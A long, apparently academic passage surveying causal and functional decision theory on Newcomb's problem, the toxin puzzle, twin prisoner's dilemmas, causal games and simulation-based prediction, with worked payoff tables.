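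If half of the agents decide each way, decisions and predictions occur together in this model in the same proportions as in the table for Eells's graph. No record of past decisions, acts and predictions, however long, could distinguish the two graphs. They imply different outcomes if something sets the decision from outside.

| Calculation | Eells's graph: one box / both | Spohn's graph: one box / both |
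|---|---|---|
| Condition on the decision | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Condition on the act, knowing she decided on one box | $990,000 / $991,000 | $990,000 / $991,000 |
| Intervene on the decision | $500,000 / $501,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |

The middle row assumes rare, random slips, as before. It shows that screening-off works in Spohn's graph too. Once the agent knows her decision, her act gives her no more news about the box, and if she could still choose the act afresh she would gain $1,000 by taking both. So moving the common cause to the decision isn't enough to recommend one-boxing. The agent must also be choosing her decision, with the act simply following from it. (Whether she can set the act separately is a question about interventions that the graph doesn't settle.)

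Spohn thinks the point is easier to see in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. One evening, a scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you have formed the intention to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but have no after-effects. The scientist detects intentions with a device called a cerebroscope, and the payment depends only on its reading, not on whether you drink the toxin.

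The prize is harder to win than it looks. By noon the cerebroscope has given its reading, so drinking can only make you ill. You know this in advance, and it is hard to sincerely intend to do something you know you will have no reason to do.

Suppose you would pay $500 to avoid the illness and the cerebroscope is right 99% of the time. If you decide only at noon, the reading can't depend on your decision, and drinking leaves you $500 worse off whatever the reading was. If you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the reading and whether you drink. Deciding to drink is then worth 0.99 × $10,000 − $500 = $9,400, and deciding not to is worth 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. So you should decide to drink, and then do so at noon without reconsidering.

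This depends on what it means to have decided. For Spohn, deciding includes intending to keep to the decision until the time comes to act, and it excludes even the thought that you might reconsider. If you keep the option of changing your mind at noon, you haven't decided, and a good cerebroscope would detect that.

Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, also sees a likeness between the two problems, but concludes that both show you can have a reason to intend to do something without having a reason to do it. On this view, the $9,400 is a reason to be in a certain state of mind at midnight, but not a reason to drink at noon. Spohn avoids this separation by counting the intention and the act as a single decision.

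Spohn also gives a smoking example. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone with the desire may as well smoke, as Cheryl may as well eat her banana. This case has the same causal structure as Eells's graph. Now suppose instead that the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, by some route that doesn't involve smoking. Then, Spohn argues, you shouldn't have the desire, and so you shouldn't smoke. This is good advice for anyone who can still avoid the desire. But a person who already has it gains nothing by abstaining, since the harm comes from the desire alone. The two-boxer thinks she is in a very similar position.

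### Where the backward arrow comes from

When a modeller leaves the decision out of Spohn's graph, only the act and the prediction remain. Spohn connects them with an arrow from the act (D) to the prediction (P). He describes it as a "shadow arrow" that stands in for their missing common cause, the decision, although it looks like backward causation.

It takes two steps to get there, and one of them needs a special rule.

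1. Delete D*. When a deleted variable was a common cause of two others, the usual rule draws an arrow from the earlier of the two to the later one. The prediction comes before the act, so the rule gives P → D. In the smaller graph, such an arrow no longer has to mean that one variable influences the other. It may mean only that they had a common cause.
2. Intervene on the act, because the agent is about to set it herself. P → D disappears, and with it all trace of the connection, which leaves the standard graph that favours two-boxing.

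Spohn changes the rule in step 1. When the deleted variable is the agent's present decision, the new arrow always runs from her act to the decision's other effects, whatever order they come in. The arrow is then D → P, and step 2 does not remove it. Its probabilities are the same as in the full graph, so one box is again worth $990,000 and both are worth $11,000.

Spohn defends the change by comparing early and late effects. Suppose a second machine detects the same decision but gives its reading the day after the act. The usual rule keeps the arrow from the act to that reading but removes the arrow for the earlier prediction. The decision causes both readings in the same way, so he sees no reason for their dates to matter.

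The two readings can be treated alike by dropping both arrows, though they probably shouldn't be. A two-boxer would drop both, since moving the agent's hand changes neither reading. Spohn's rule has the advantage of preserving the information that the two variables had a common cause, which is useful to someone choosing a decision but misleading to someone choosing only an act. If a bystander moves the agent's hand according to a coin toss, as in the experiment described earlier, the arrow from D to P wrongly implies that the prediction will match the coin. Spohn's full graph doesn't imply this, because the coin is independent of the agent's decision. Where the two graphs disagree, the full one should be trusted.

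Spohn regards all this as CDT because every arrow in the full graph is an ordinary causal arrow. He still tells the person with the smoker's gene to smoke, and in general he rejects merely evidential connections as reasons for acting. He makes an exception only when the intention itself is the common cause. He says the whole argument "stands and falls" with the possibility that decisions have effects besides the acts they lead to. That possibility is easy to grant, since people's faces and gestures often give away their intentions.

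### When is the decision made?

Spohn's graph requires the decision to come before the prediction. The toxin puzzle meets this requirement by stipulation, because the scientist asks for an intention by midnight. In Newcomb's problem, the agent may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them, after the prediction has been made.

Spohn answers that the agent may begin to deliberate at that point without deciding then. She may have been committed to one box all along and discover this by deliberating. People have many beliefs that they have never thought about. You have probably never considered whether polar bears live in the wild in Africa, but you already believed that they don't. Spohn trusts that introspection will often show you the same thing about decisions, when you think a question over and find that you had already settled it. The predictor could detect such a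 commitment by watching how consistently rational the agent has been. Spohn concedes that being decided without ever having reflected sounds strange and "may be the weak part" of his account of Newcomb's problem, but he insists that it is the only weak part and that it doesn't affect his account of the toxin puzzle.

This reasoning is also circular. The agent is supposed to have been committed to one box simply by being rational. But one-boxing is rational only if Spohn's graph is correct, and his graph is correct only if she was committed early. An equally consistent agent who accepts Eells's graph has been committed to taking both boxes all along, and a predictor who watched her would have left the large box empty. Each agent can call her own commitment the rational one, so we can't appeal to rationality to determine which commitment a rational agent would have had.

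Viger and colleagues single out Spohn's reasoning as the only earlier argument directly relevant to theirs. Their common cause is the agent's whole psychological make-up rather than just a decision, and they treat the process from interview to choice as one unit, like a golf swing. A golfer's follow-through happens after the ball has gone, so it can't affect the shot. Yet golfers who plan to stop at the moment of contact hit bad shots, because they can't perform the first half of a good swing on its own. Viger and colleagues imagine a golfer with a sore shoulder who reasons by dominance that the ball is already either well struck or not, so she may as well stop swinging, and who then hits one bad shot after another.

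The analogy explains how dominance reasoning can go wrong when two stages aren't independent. But the golfer's stages are linked because of how bodies work. If she could make a perfect swing and then have someone catch the club just after contact, she would save her shoulder and lose nothing. Whether the same is true of the boxes depends on whether a person who was disposed to take one box at her interview can later take both.

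Neal thinks she can, and objects to both papers that people do reconsider their views and sometimes come to quite different conclusions. In his version of the problem, the participant goes into a deliberation room after the boxes have been filled, with pencil and paper and as much time as she needs. Neal regards this as essential, because any thinking she does before the prediction could affect it, and then EDT and CDT might not disagree. He scorns Peter Slezak's proposal to build a predictor from brain recordings, which can reveal a decision some 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Such a device would fit Spohn's graph almost perfectly, since the decision would come first and cause both the reading and the act, but it would leave the participant less than half a second to think.

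*The Newcomb Problem*, a paper in *Synthese*, divides the story at the same place. It argues that until the predictor has gathered its information, you can still influence what goes into the opaque box, so you should commit to taking only that box. After that, two-boxing is rational. The paper therefore agrees with Spohn about the early decision, but not that you should go on to take one box.

Spohn would reply that an agent who expects to reconsider a decision hasn't yet made one, which is why each act in his graphs has exactly one decision as its parent. But he allows that people sometimes decide twice. In his example, a woman sincerely promises to marry a man and two weeks later, just as firmly, no longer wants to. Her first decision was real, and anyone who read her mind at the time would have wrongly predicted the wedding. The rule of one decision per act describes how things look to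 the agent when she commits herself, while Neal's objection is about what she can do afterwards.

The predictor's accuracy limits how often this can happen. Suppose that half of the participants arrive committed to one box and half to both, that the predictor reads these commitments perfectly, and that a share r of the one-box group change their minds after the boxes are full. They take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000 each. The predictor is wrong about each of them, so it is wrong about r / (1 + r) of all two-boxers. If that error rate is 1%, r can be at most 1/99. If the predictor is right about only 60% of two-boxers, up to two-thirds of the one-box group could switch. EDT recommends one box in either case, but only the very accurate predictor provides much evidence that early commitments hold.

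Even then, the record shows that people seldom change their minds without the predictor foreseeing it, not that they can't. The predictor might be so accurate because participants rarely change their minds, as Spohn's graph requires, or because it can tell who will. If it can tell who will, it is detecting something that also governs what a participant would conclude if she thought again. The common cause is then less like a decision she has already made and more like the rule by which she makes decisions.

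## Making the policy or the program the common cause

A rule for making decisions can be a variable in a causal graph. In the transparent Newcomb problem, the agent may see a full box or an empty one and can respond to each in two ways, so there are four possible policies. MacDermott and colleagues add her policy to the graph as the common cause of her act and the prediction. They also add the rule that determines each of the other variables.

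### A parent for every variable

A mechanised causal graph has two layers. The lower layer contains the ordinary variables, such as the act, the prediction and the payoff. Each ordinary variable has exactly one parent in the upper layer, called its mechanism. The mechanism's value fixes the variable's probabilities given its ordinary parents. The mechanism of an act is the agent's policy. For Cheryl's banana, the mechanism's value would be "eat one with chance 0.9 if deficient and 0.1 if not", and its other possible values would be other eating habits.

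Write π for the agent's policy and ρ for the predictor's mechanism. In Newcomb's problem the arrows are:

- π → D: the policy determines the act.
- π → ρ → P: the predictor's mechanism depends on the agent's policy and fixes the prediction.
- D → U ← P: act and prediction together determine the payoff, U.

The act and the prediction match because π causes both, so the modeller can drop the unknown factor in Eells's graph. It is also easier to accept that the agent has a policy before the prediction than that she has already made Spohn's early decision. A chess program specifies a move even for positions it has never been given, and an agent can likewise have a policy for the boxes without having heard of them. If she would think for an hour and change her mind twice, her policy is whatever she would end up doing.

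The three decision theories then differ in a single formula. Let O stand for what the agent has observed, and E for an expected value:

- EDT: choose the act d with the highest E[U | D = d, O = o].
- CDT: choose the act d with the highest E[U | do(D = d), O = o].
- FDT: choose the policy p with the highest E[U | do(π = p)].

In the plain problem there is nothing to observe. An EDT agent treats her act as evidence about π, and so about ρ and the prediction. A CDT agent's intervention cuts the arrow from π to D, after which her act tells her nothing about the prediction. An FDT agent sets π itself, and the change reaches the payoff by both routes. All three reach the same figures as before. (Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose only the output for her current observation. MacDermott and colleagues simplify this to choosing the whole policy.)

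### Predicting a response instead of an act

In the transparent problem the agent sees the box, which adds an arrow from P to D. If the predictor predicts her act, there is also an arrow from D to P, and an agent who takes one box when the large box is empty and both when it is full makes every prediction false. MacDermott and colleagues credit Christopher Meacham with the proposal to forbid such policies. They prefer Drescher's wording, in which the predictor asks what she would do on seeing a full box, and they draw from it the general principle that a prediction should depend on the agent's policy, never on her act. A modeller can then combine any probability of a full box, given the policy, with any response to the box without creating a cycle.

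All four policies now have definite expected winnings. The predictor is right 99% of the time about what the agent would do on seeing a full box:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Chance that the box is full | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| one box | both boxes | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| both boxes | one box | 0.01 | $10,010 |
| both boxes | both boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 |

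The second row beats the first by $10 because the predictor misjudges this agent 1% of the time, and she then collects the thousand.

The third row is the contradicting agent, whose equations had no solution. She now has an ordinary but poor prospect. The predictor usually foresees that she would take both boxes if the large one were full, so it leaves that box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. The predictor's label, "two boxes", still doesn't match what she does, but the prediction was about her response to a full box, and she saw an empty one.

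The repair makes the predictor's accuracy harder to check than in the plain problem, where every choice shows whether the prediction was right. Of 1,000 people who would take both boxes on seeing the million, 990 find the box empty, and what they do then doesn't show what they would have done had they seen the million. To find out, an outsider would have to fill the boxes regardless of the prediction and watch what people take.

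EDT and CDT agents take both boxes whatever they see, so they are in the last row. An FDT agent compares the four rows without conditioning on what she sees. She picks the second, so she leaves the thousand if the large box is full.

This takes two changes to CDT, and both are necessary. The agent has to set her policy rather than only her act, and she has to evaluate it without conditioning on what she sees. If she makes only the first change, she still conditions on the full box, so a policy of taking both is worth $1,001,000 and a policy of taking one is worth $1,000,000. If she makes only the second, her act doesn't change the prediction, and two-boxing is again worth $1,000 more. Decision theorists call a theory that makes both changes updateless, because the agent doesn't update on her observation before choosing.

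MacDermott and colleagues use promises to motivate updatelessness. If a CDT or EDT agent were offered the chance, before the prediction, to bind herself to leaving the thousand when faced with a full box, she would accept, because it raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. An agent who acts as she would have promised to act gets the same result without the offer.

*On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, disputes that this makes leaving the thousand rational. It holds that the rational choice is to take both boxes, while granting that most people who do so leave with $1,000 and nearly all the one-boxers become millionaires. As it reads them, Yudkowsky and Soares judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it pays. The table supports them on which pattern pays better, but someone already looking at a million dollars is no longer in the position the table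 describes, and she can get another thousand by taking both boxes.

### Two copies of one program

In Newcomb's problem, setting the agent's policy changes the prediction because the predictor has studied that very policy. The twin prisoner's dilemma has no such link. Two copies of the same program, running on separate machines, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They can't communicate, but each knows that the other is a copy. Soares and Fallenstein give these payoffs to the first copy, and the second copy's are symmetrical:

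| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

A CDT agent takes the probability p that her twin cooperates as given. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, so each gets 1 instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

Setting the policy instead of the act doesn't automatically help, because "setting the policy" can mean two things. MacDermott and colleagues describe the two policies as the results of compiling the same source code twice.

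- On the physical reading, an intervention changes the result of one compilation. The twin's machine is unaffected, p stays where it was, and the comparison is again 2p against 2p + 1.
- On the logical reading, an intervention changes what the code compiles to everywhere. The twin's policy is then downstream of the agent's, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1.

The twin needn't be a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an opponent who does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. On the logical reading, cooperating is then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The two are equal when the opponent matches the agent 75% of the time. This threshold is much higher than Newcomb's 50.05% because the gain from defecting is large compared with the reward for cooperating.

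A shared policy doesn't guarantee matching acts either, if the policy involves chance. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) study players who forget whether they have already moved, and so use one policy for two moves. In their graphs, each arrow from the shared policy to a move stands for an independent draw from that policy. If twins share a policy of cooperating with probability c, their acts will sometimes differ, and each gets an average payoff of 1 + c, so cooperating for certain is still the best shared policy.

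MacDermott and colleagues combine the choice between conditioning, physical intervention and logical intervention with the choice between updating and not updating. The result is six theories:

| Theory | What the agent does to the model | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | conditions on her act and observation | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | sets her act, conditions on her observation | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
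| Updateful FDT | does the same as CDT, in a logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | conditions on her policy | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | sets her policy, in a physical graph | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | sets her policy, in a logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

The updateless theories differ from the others on the transparent Newcomb problem, and the physical versions of CDT differ from all the other theories on the twin problem. An agent who follows updateless CDT wins the million using only ordinary causal arrows, so winning it doesn't require FDT's logical graph. The logical graph changes the result only when the other party runs a copy of the agent's program and hasn't examined the agent herself.

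MacDermott and colleagues had not seen updateful FDT in earlier work. To build its graph, they suggest reversing the arrow from policy to act, so that choosing an act logically determines the policy. In the transparent problem, this again creates a loop from act to policy to prediction and back to the act, but intervening on the act breaks the loop.

### The case for changing the output everywhere

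FDT relies on a relation that Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call subjunctive dependence. It means that all implementations of one mathematical function give the same result, even in the hypothetical cases an agent considers while choosing. A CDT agent who holds p fixed while varying her own act considers cases in which one program returns two answers to the same input. Those cases are impossible, so according to FDT they shouldn't influence her choice.

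Soares and Fallenstein add an argument about timing. An engineer who can alter one of the copies after the copying should make it defect, while an engineer who writes the program before the copying should make it cooperate. CDT correctly recommends both. If a CDT program could rewrite itself before the copying, it would make itself cooperate, expecting a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If it missed that chance and got another after the copying, it would decline, even though its preferences had not changed, because it would now treat its twin's behaviour as independent of its own.

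A defender of CDT can answer that the two occasions differ, since an early change reaches both copies and a late one reaches only one. That is true of changes an engineer makes, but whether it is true of a choice depends on what a program does when it chooses. A copy that is deliberating is running the code it shares with its twin, so any reasoning that ends in "defect" is also taking place on the other machine. In this respect deliberating is more like writing the program than altering one copy, which seems to me the strongest point in FDT's favour.

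An EDT agent also cooperates with her twin, so a reader may wonder why anyone needs a logical graph. Soares and Fallenstein answer with a case of blackmail. An artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. He sends it a message demanding $100 million if exactly one of these is true:

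- there is no scandal, and the agent will pay on getting the message;
- there is a scandal, and the agent won't pay.

The message explains all this, and it arrives. If the agent pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. EDT therefore recommends paying. But an agent with a policy of paying gets the message whenever there is no scandal, which is 99.6% of the time, and its expected loss is about $100.2 million. An agent with a policy of refusing loses only $0.6 million on average. An FDT agent refuses, because its program's output affects the researcher's prediction but not the scandal. Logical dependence is thus meant to be narrower than correlation and wider than physical causation. (Updateless EDT also refuses here, since the policy on its own is no evidence of a scandal.)

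### How anyone could discover a logical dependence

Someone who wants to use one of these theories has to get the probabilities from somewhere. MacDermott and colleagues compare what each would take:

- For EDT, watch similar agents facing the problem and record what they see, do and receive.
- For CDT, assign acts to such agents at random, from outside, so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment.
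- For updateless CDT, assign policies at random instead of acts.

They have no experiment to offer for FDT. An experimenter can replace one program with another, but can't make a given program return a different output on every machine and in every predictor's model of it at once. They conclude that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how an FDT agent would learn what she needs to know.

Soares and Fallenstein had already conceded much of this. Their graph for the twins has one node for the algorithm, with arrows to both acts, but they had no general method for drawing such a graph. It isn't clear how to recognise an algorithm that someone has rewritten in another programming language or deliberately obscured. Finding exact copies wouldn't be enough, because many predictors work from a rough model of the agent. An earlier version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also grants that a full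 statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between functions and a way to reason about what would follow if a logical impossibility were true.

Barnett's Oxford thesis, *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, emphasizes the second of these needs. If a deterministic program returns "cooperate" for some input, it does so necessarily, just as 2 + 2 necessarily equals 4. To suppose that it returns "defect" for that input is to suppose a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that defecting has an enormous payoff. Barnett says that Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a technical problem rather than a philosophical one, because people manage to reason about mathematical claims whose truth they don't know. That reply has some force, since we also reason about causes without an agreed account of what causation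 is, though users of CDT can at least describe the experiment that would correct them.

Barnett's own proposal keeps the policy as the common cause. The agent supposes that she had been running a different decision function and that her twin had been running the same one as her, rather than that her actual function had a different output. This supposition is false but not contradictory. The policy node then stands for the earliest physical thing that implements the agent's way of deciding. For a program, this is the original source code, even if it was only pseudocode on a napkin. The initial state of the universe doesn't qualify because it doesn't implement the program, even though in a deterministic world one could in principle work out the source code from it. Barnett believes the resulting theory is equivalent to Spohn's.

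For the twins, this means intervening one step further back, on their shared source code. Both policies descend from that code in the physical graph, so setting it changes both, and cooperating is worth 2 while defecting is worth 1. Part of the apparent disagreement about logic is therefore about how far back to intervene.

Barnett disagrees with Soares and Fallenstein on this point in another blackmail case. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident that the agent would pay. After he has taken the copy, the agent can rewrite itself so that it always refuses. If it treats the copy as causally separate from itself, it takes the chance of blackmail to be a fixed p. Its expected cost is then $150 million × p if it rewrites itself and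 $100 million × p if it doesn't, so it doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein take this to show that even an updateless CDT agent needs logical dependence. Barnett replies that the copy descends from the original code. If that code is the policy node, a policy of refusing affects the researcher through ordinary causation, and he never releases the virus.

Barnett's account and FDT still differ when the programs have no shared origin. Suppose two programmers who have never met write programs that happen to compute the same function. On Barnett's account, setting one program's source code does not affect the other, so the programs should defect. An FDT agent should cooperate, because the function is the same. Only logic connects the two acts here, and this is also where an FDT agent most needs the missing account of when two functions count as the same or similar.

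MacDermott and colleagues suggest updateless EDT as an easier substitute for FDT. It gives the same recommendations as FDT in all three problems in the table, and its probabilities can come from ordinary observation. As far as they can tell, it differs from FDT only in problems such as the smoking case, which some philosophers think are badly defined. But it inherits a difficulty from plain EDT, which is that an agent who is certain of her own policy can't condition on having another one.

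### Where the loop returns

In all these graphs, the agent's policy either has no parents or descends only from source code. But people choose policies for reasons, including how the predictor works. If the predictor also chooses its rule based on the agent's policy, the policy and the rule depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote that twins' policies could cause each other, but set the idea aside because they are modelling one agent's point of view.

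Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, model all the players at once. In their mechanised games, a player's policy can have arrows from any other mechanism, including the other players' policies. In one example, a worker, who may be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university, and a firm that sees only her education decides whether to hire her. The firm's hiring policy affects whether university is worth the trouble, and which workers get a degree affects whether it is a sign of hard work. The lower layer of the graph is still acyclic, because the worker moves first, but in the upper layer the two policies have arrows to each other.

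Hammond and colleagues model the choice of each policy with a rationality relation, which lists the policies a player might adopt for each setting of the other mechanisms. An equation would allow only one policy per setting, which is too restrictive because a player may be indifferent between several. If the players always give a best response, the combinations that satisfy every relation are the game's Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing policy alone. Hammond and colleagues liken these combinations to the solutions of a cyclic causal model, and say that there may be many or none.

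The transparent problem becomes such a game if the predictor is a player who wants only to be right about the act. It fills the box to predict one-boxing and leaves it empty to predict two-boxing, and the agent wants money. Leaving aside policies that involve chance, there are three equilibria:

| Agent's policy | Large box | Prediction | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both boxes, whatever she sees | empty | right | $1,000 |
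| One box if full, both if empty | empty | right | $1,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | full | wrong | $1,001,000 |

The last row shows the contradicting agent again. The predictor will be wrong about her whatever it does, so it has no reason to leave the box empty, and with the box full she couldn't do better. Nobody leaves the thousand beside a full box in any of the three, because an agent who takes the full box as given always gains by taking both.

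A stricter relation requires each policy to be best in every situation that could arise, including those that don't, which game theorists call subgame perfection. The agent must then take both boxes whatever she sees, so only the first row is still a solution. The number of solutions to this loop therefore depends on the modeller's assumptions about rationality as well as the payoffs.

An agent can escape the loop by committing first. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, represent commitment as an intervention on the leading player's policy, which removes the arrows into it and leaves the other player to respond. In their example, the leader gets 2 in the only equilibrium. By committing to an action that is worse for her whatever the other player does, she changes his response and gets 3. Similarly, if the agent with the boxes commits to taking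 one box whatever she sees, the predictor can be right only by filling that box, and she gets $1,000,000. Committing to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty was the best policy under Drescher's wording, but it no longer guarantees her the $1,000,000, because the predictor would be right about her whether it filled the box or left it empty.

This works only if the predictor learns of the commitment before it chooses. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the players choose their policies from those made after, and Mishra and colleagues extend the distinction to interventions that only some players can see. If the agent's policy in the first row of the table is changed to one-boxing, she gets $1,000,000 when the predictor sees the change. When it doesn't, the box stays empty and she gets nothing. In a game, do(π = p) is therefore incomplete until the modeller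 specifies who can respond to it. In the mechanised graph of Newcomb's problem, the arrow from the agent's policy to the predictor's mechanism already shows that the predictor can respond.

Some loops between policies have no solution. Fox and colleagues describe a version of matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each choose a side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In this version, Bob must choose a side in advance and confirm it on the day, but he can't remember his first choice, and he loses if the two disagree. Alice can exploit him if he always picks the same side, but if he picks at random each time, he risks contradicting himself and would do better to settle on one side. No pair of policies is therefore stable, even when both players may randomise at each move. An equilibrium does exist if Bob can toss a coin once at the outset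 and use the result for both choices. In the graph, that toss is a new variable with arrows to both of his moves, which makes it a common cause.

Even where equilibria exist, a mechanised game doesn't show how the players reach one. Hammond and colleagues contrast their approach with settable systems, a framework in which the modeller specifies the procedures players use to choose an action or to select among several equilibria. Without such a procedure, the model of the transparent problem doesn't determine whether the agent gets $1,000 or $1,001,000.

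## Unrolling the prediction into a simulated run and a real run

Some versions of Newcomb's problem specify how the predictor makes its prediction. Suppose that before it fills the boxes, it simulates the agent in detail, going through the whole situation. If the simulated agent takes one box, the predictor fills the large box, and if she takes both, the predictor leaves it empty. Then the real agent chooses.

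Unrolling splits the single act D into two acts, D₁ in the simulated run and D₂ in the real one. The arrows run from D₁ to the prediction, and from the prediction and D₂ to the payoff. The graph has no loop, and the arrow from act to prediction no longer looks like backward causation, because D₁ happens before the prediction. Both acts also depend on the agent's program, as in a common-cause model, but CDT's answer here doesn't rely on that dependence.

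### Choosing without knowing which run you are in

In Neal's analysis of this case, the agent knows how the predictor works, but nothing in her experience tells her whether she is the real agent or the simulation. Whichever she is, she wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. The real agent's winnings are:

| | She is the simulation, and the real agent takes one box | She is the simulation, and the real agent takes both | She is real, and the large box is full | She is real, and the large box is empty |
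|---|---|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $0 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Advantage of one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Taking both boxes no longer dominates. To apply CDT, the agent holds the other run's choice fixed and varies only her own. If she is the simulation, taking one box gains the real agent a million dollars, whatever the real agent does next. If she is real, it costs her $1,000, whatever the simulation did. Let s be her credence (her degree of belief) that she is the simulation. One box is better when

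s × $1,000,000 > (1 − s) × $1,000,

which simplifies to s > 1/1001. With one run of each kind, Neal sets s at one half, and one box is then ahead by $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The threshold is so low that the exact credence hardly matters. Even an agent who is 99.9% sure that she is real should take one box, though only by a dollar.

EDT also favors taking one box, by a larger margin. Neal finds that one box is worth $999,000 × a more than both, where a is the predictor's accuracy. In the running example, that is $989,010. The margin is larger because an EDT agent also treats her choice as evidence about the other run, while a CDT agent counts only what her own run causes. If both runs take one box instead of two, the real agent gains $999,000, which is twice $499,500.

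Neal and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson each published versions of this argument about twenty years ago. The philosopher David Lewis had suggested in 1979 that the best way to predict someone would be to put a replica of her in a replica of her predicament. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others wrote this without noticing that the person choosing might then be the replica.

### When the assumptions fail

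Suppose first that the simulated agent can tell she is in a simulation, perhaps because the simulated room has a slightly wrong colour. She takes one box, so the predictor fills the real one. The real agent, who can also tell which run she is in, takes both and leaves with $1,001,000. The prediction is wrong every time this happens, so a predictor with a good record must hide the difference well. A weak clue wouldn't change the agent's choice anyway. If she starts out thinking the two runs equally likely, she should take both boxes only if her evidence is more than 1,000 times as likely in the real run as in the simulated one.

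Whether a simulator could hide the difference between the simulated run and the real run depends on the agent. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider agents that are computer programs. A program receives information about its surroundings as a stream of bits, which a simulator can in principle reproduce. They think this would be easy for a program that only reads a list of numbers and returns the size of a donation. It would be much harder for one that pays the donation from its owner's online bank account, because the simulator would need a convincing copy of the bank's systems.

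For human agents, Neal assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person's thoughts would be conscious. Someone who rejects this can infer from her own consciousness that she is real. Neal would then treat the simulation as another statistical method of prediction and recommend taking both boxes.

The second assumption is that the simulation cares about the real agent's money. The predictor will presumably shut the simulation down soon after it chooses, so a simulation that cares only about itself gains nothing from either choice. The agent should then choose as if she were real, so EDT again recommends one box and CDT recommends both. Neal thinks such indifference to the real agent's money would be bizarre in someone who is never sure that she isn't the real agent. He also doubts that it is coherent, because people change from minute to minute, and anyone who cared only about her exact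 present self would have no reason to care about her own future.

That seems too hasty, because a person can care about her own future without caring about a duplicate's, and decision theory normally takes an agent's preferences as given. But the argument for taking one box requires only a little sympathy. When s is one half, it works as long as the simulation cares more than a thousandth as much about the real agent's money as the real agent does.

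Finally, if the predictor doesn't run a simulation, s is zero and taking both boxes is $1,000 better. Neal sets aside the case of an agent who is unsure whether it does, but the same arithmetic applies. Let c be the probability that the predictor simulates her. If she counts every run as equally likely to be hers, then s = c / (1 + c), and taking one box is better when c exceeds 1/1000. So a CDT agent who cares about the real agent's money should take both boxes only if she is at least 99.9% sure that the predictor has not simulated her.

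### A predictor with nothing but statistics

Neal's realistic predictor meets that condition. It sorts people into categories by such things as birthplace, height and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and it knows what share of each category takes one box. Asking people what they would do isn't a reliable way to learn these shares, so the predictor tricks a sample of people into believing that they face a predictor with a proven record, and watches what they take. It repeats this with different claims about its accuracy until it finds one that it can live up to. (Someone in such a sample does influence later predictions, but only predictions about other people, so she has no financial reason to leave the thousand.)

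In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and 20% to a category in which 55% do. If the predictor always predicted the majority choice in each category, it would be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. To make these accuracies equal, it predicts one box for everyone in the second category and, with probability 0.139, for each person in the first. It is then right about 77.0% of each group. In a second example, with three categories, the highest accuracy it can achieve for both groups equally is 70.7%. Both 77.0% and 70.7% are far above the 50.05% at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

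The average winnings in the first example show why people disagree about this predictor:

| | Chance of a full box | One-boxers' average | Two-boxers' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First category (80% of people) | 0.139 | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Second category (20%) | 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everyone | 0.770 for one-boxers, 0.230 for two-boxers | $770,000 | $231,000 |

Within each category, two-boxers get $1,000 more. One-boxers do better overall because most of them are in the second category, where the box is always full. An agent wouldn't change categories by changing her choice.

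Neal concludes that a participant should take both boxes, and supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, based on what most people would do. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is, say, either 80% or 20%, but not which. A participant who sees herself as typical should think her choice has an 80% chance of matching the majority's, so EDT recommends taking one box. But either everyone's box is full or everyone's is empty, and in both cases the two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, so one-boxers can't defend their choice by saying that it makes them richer.

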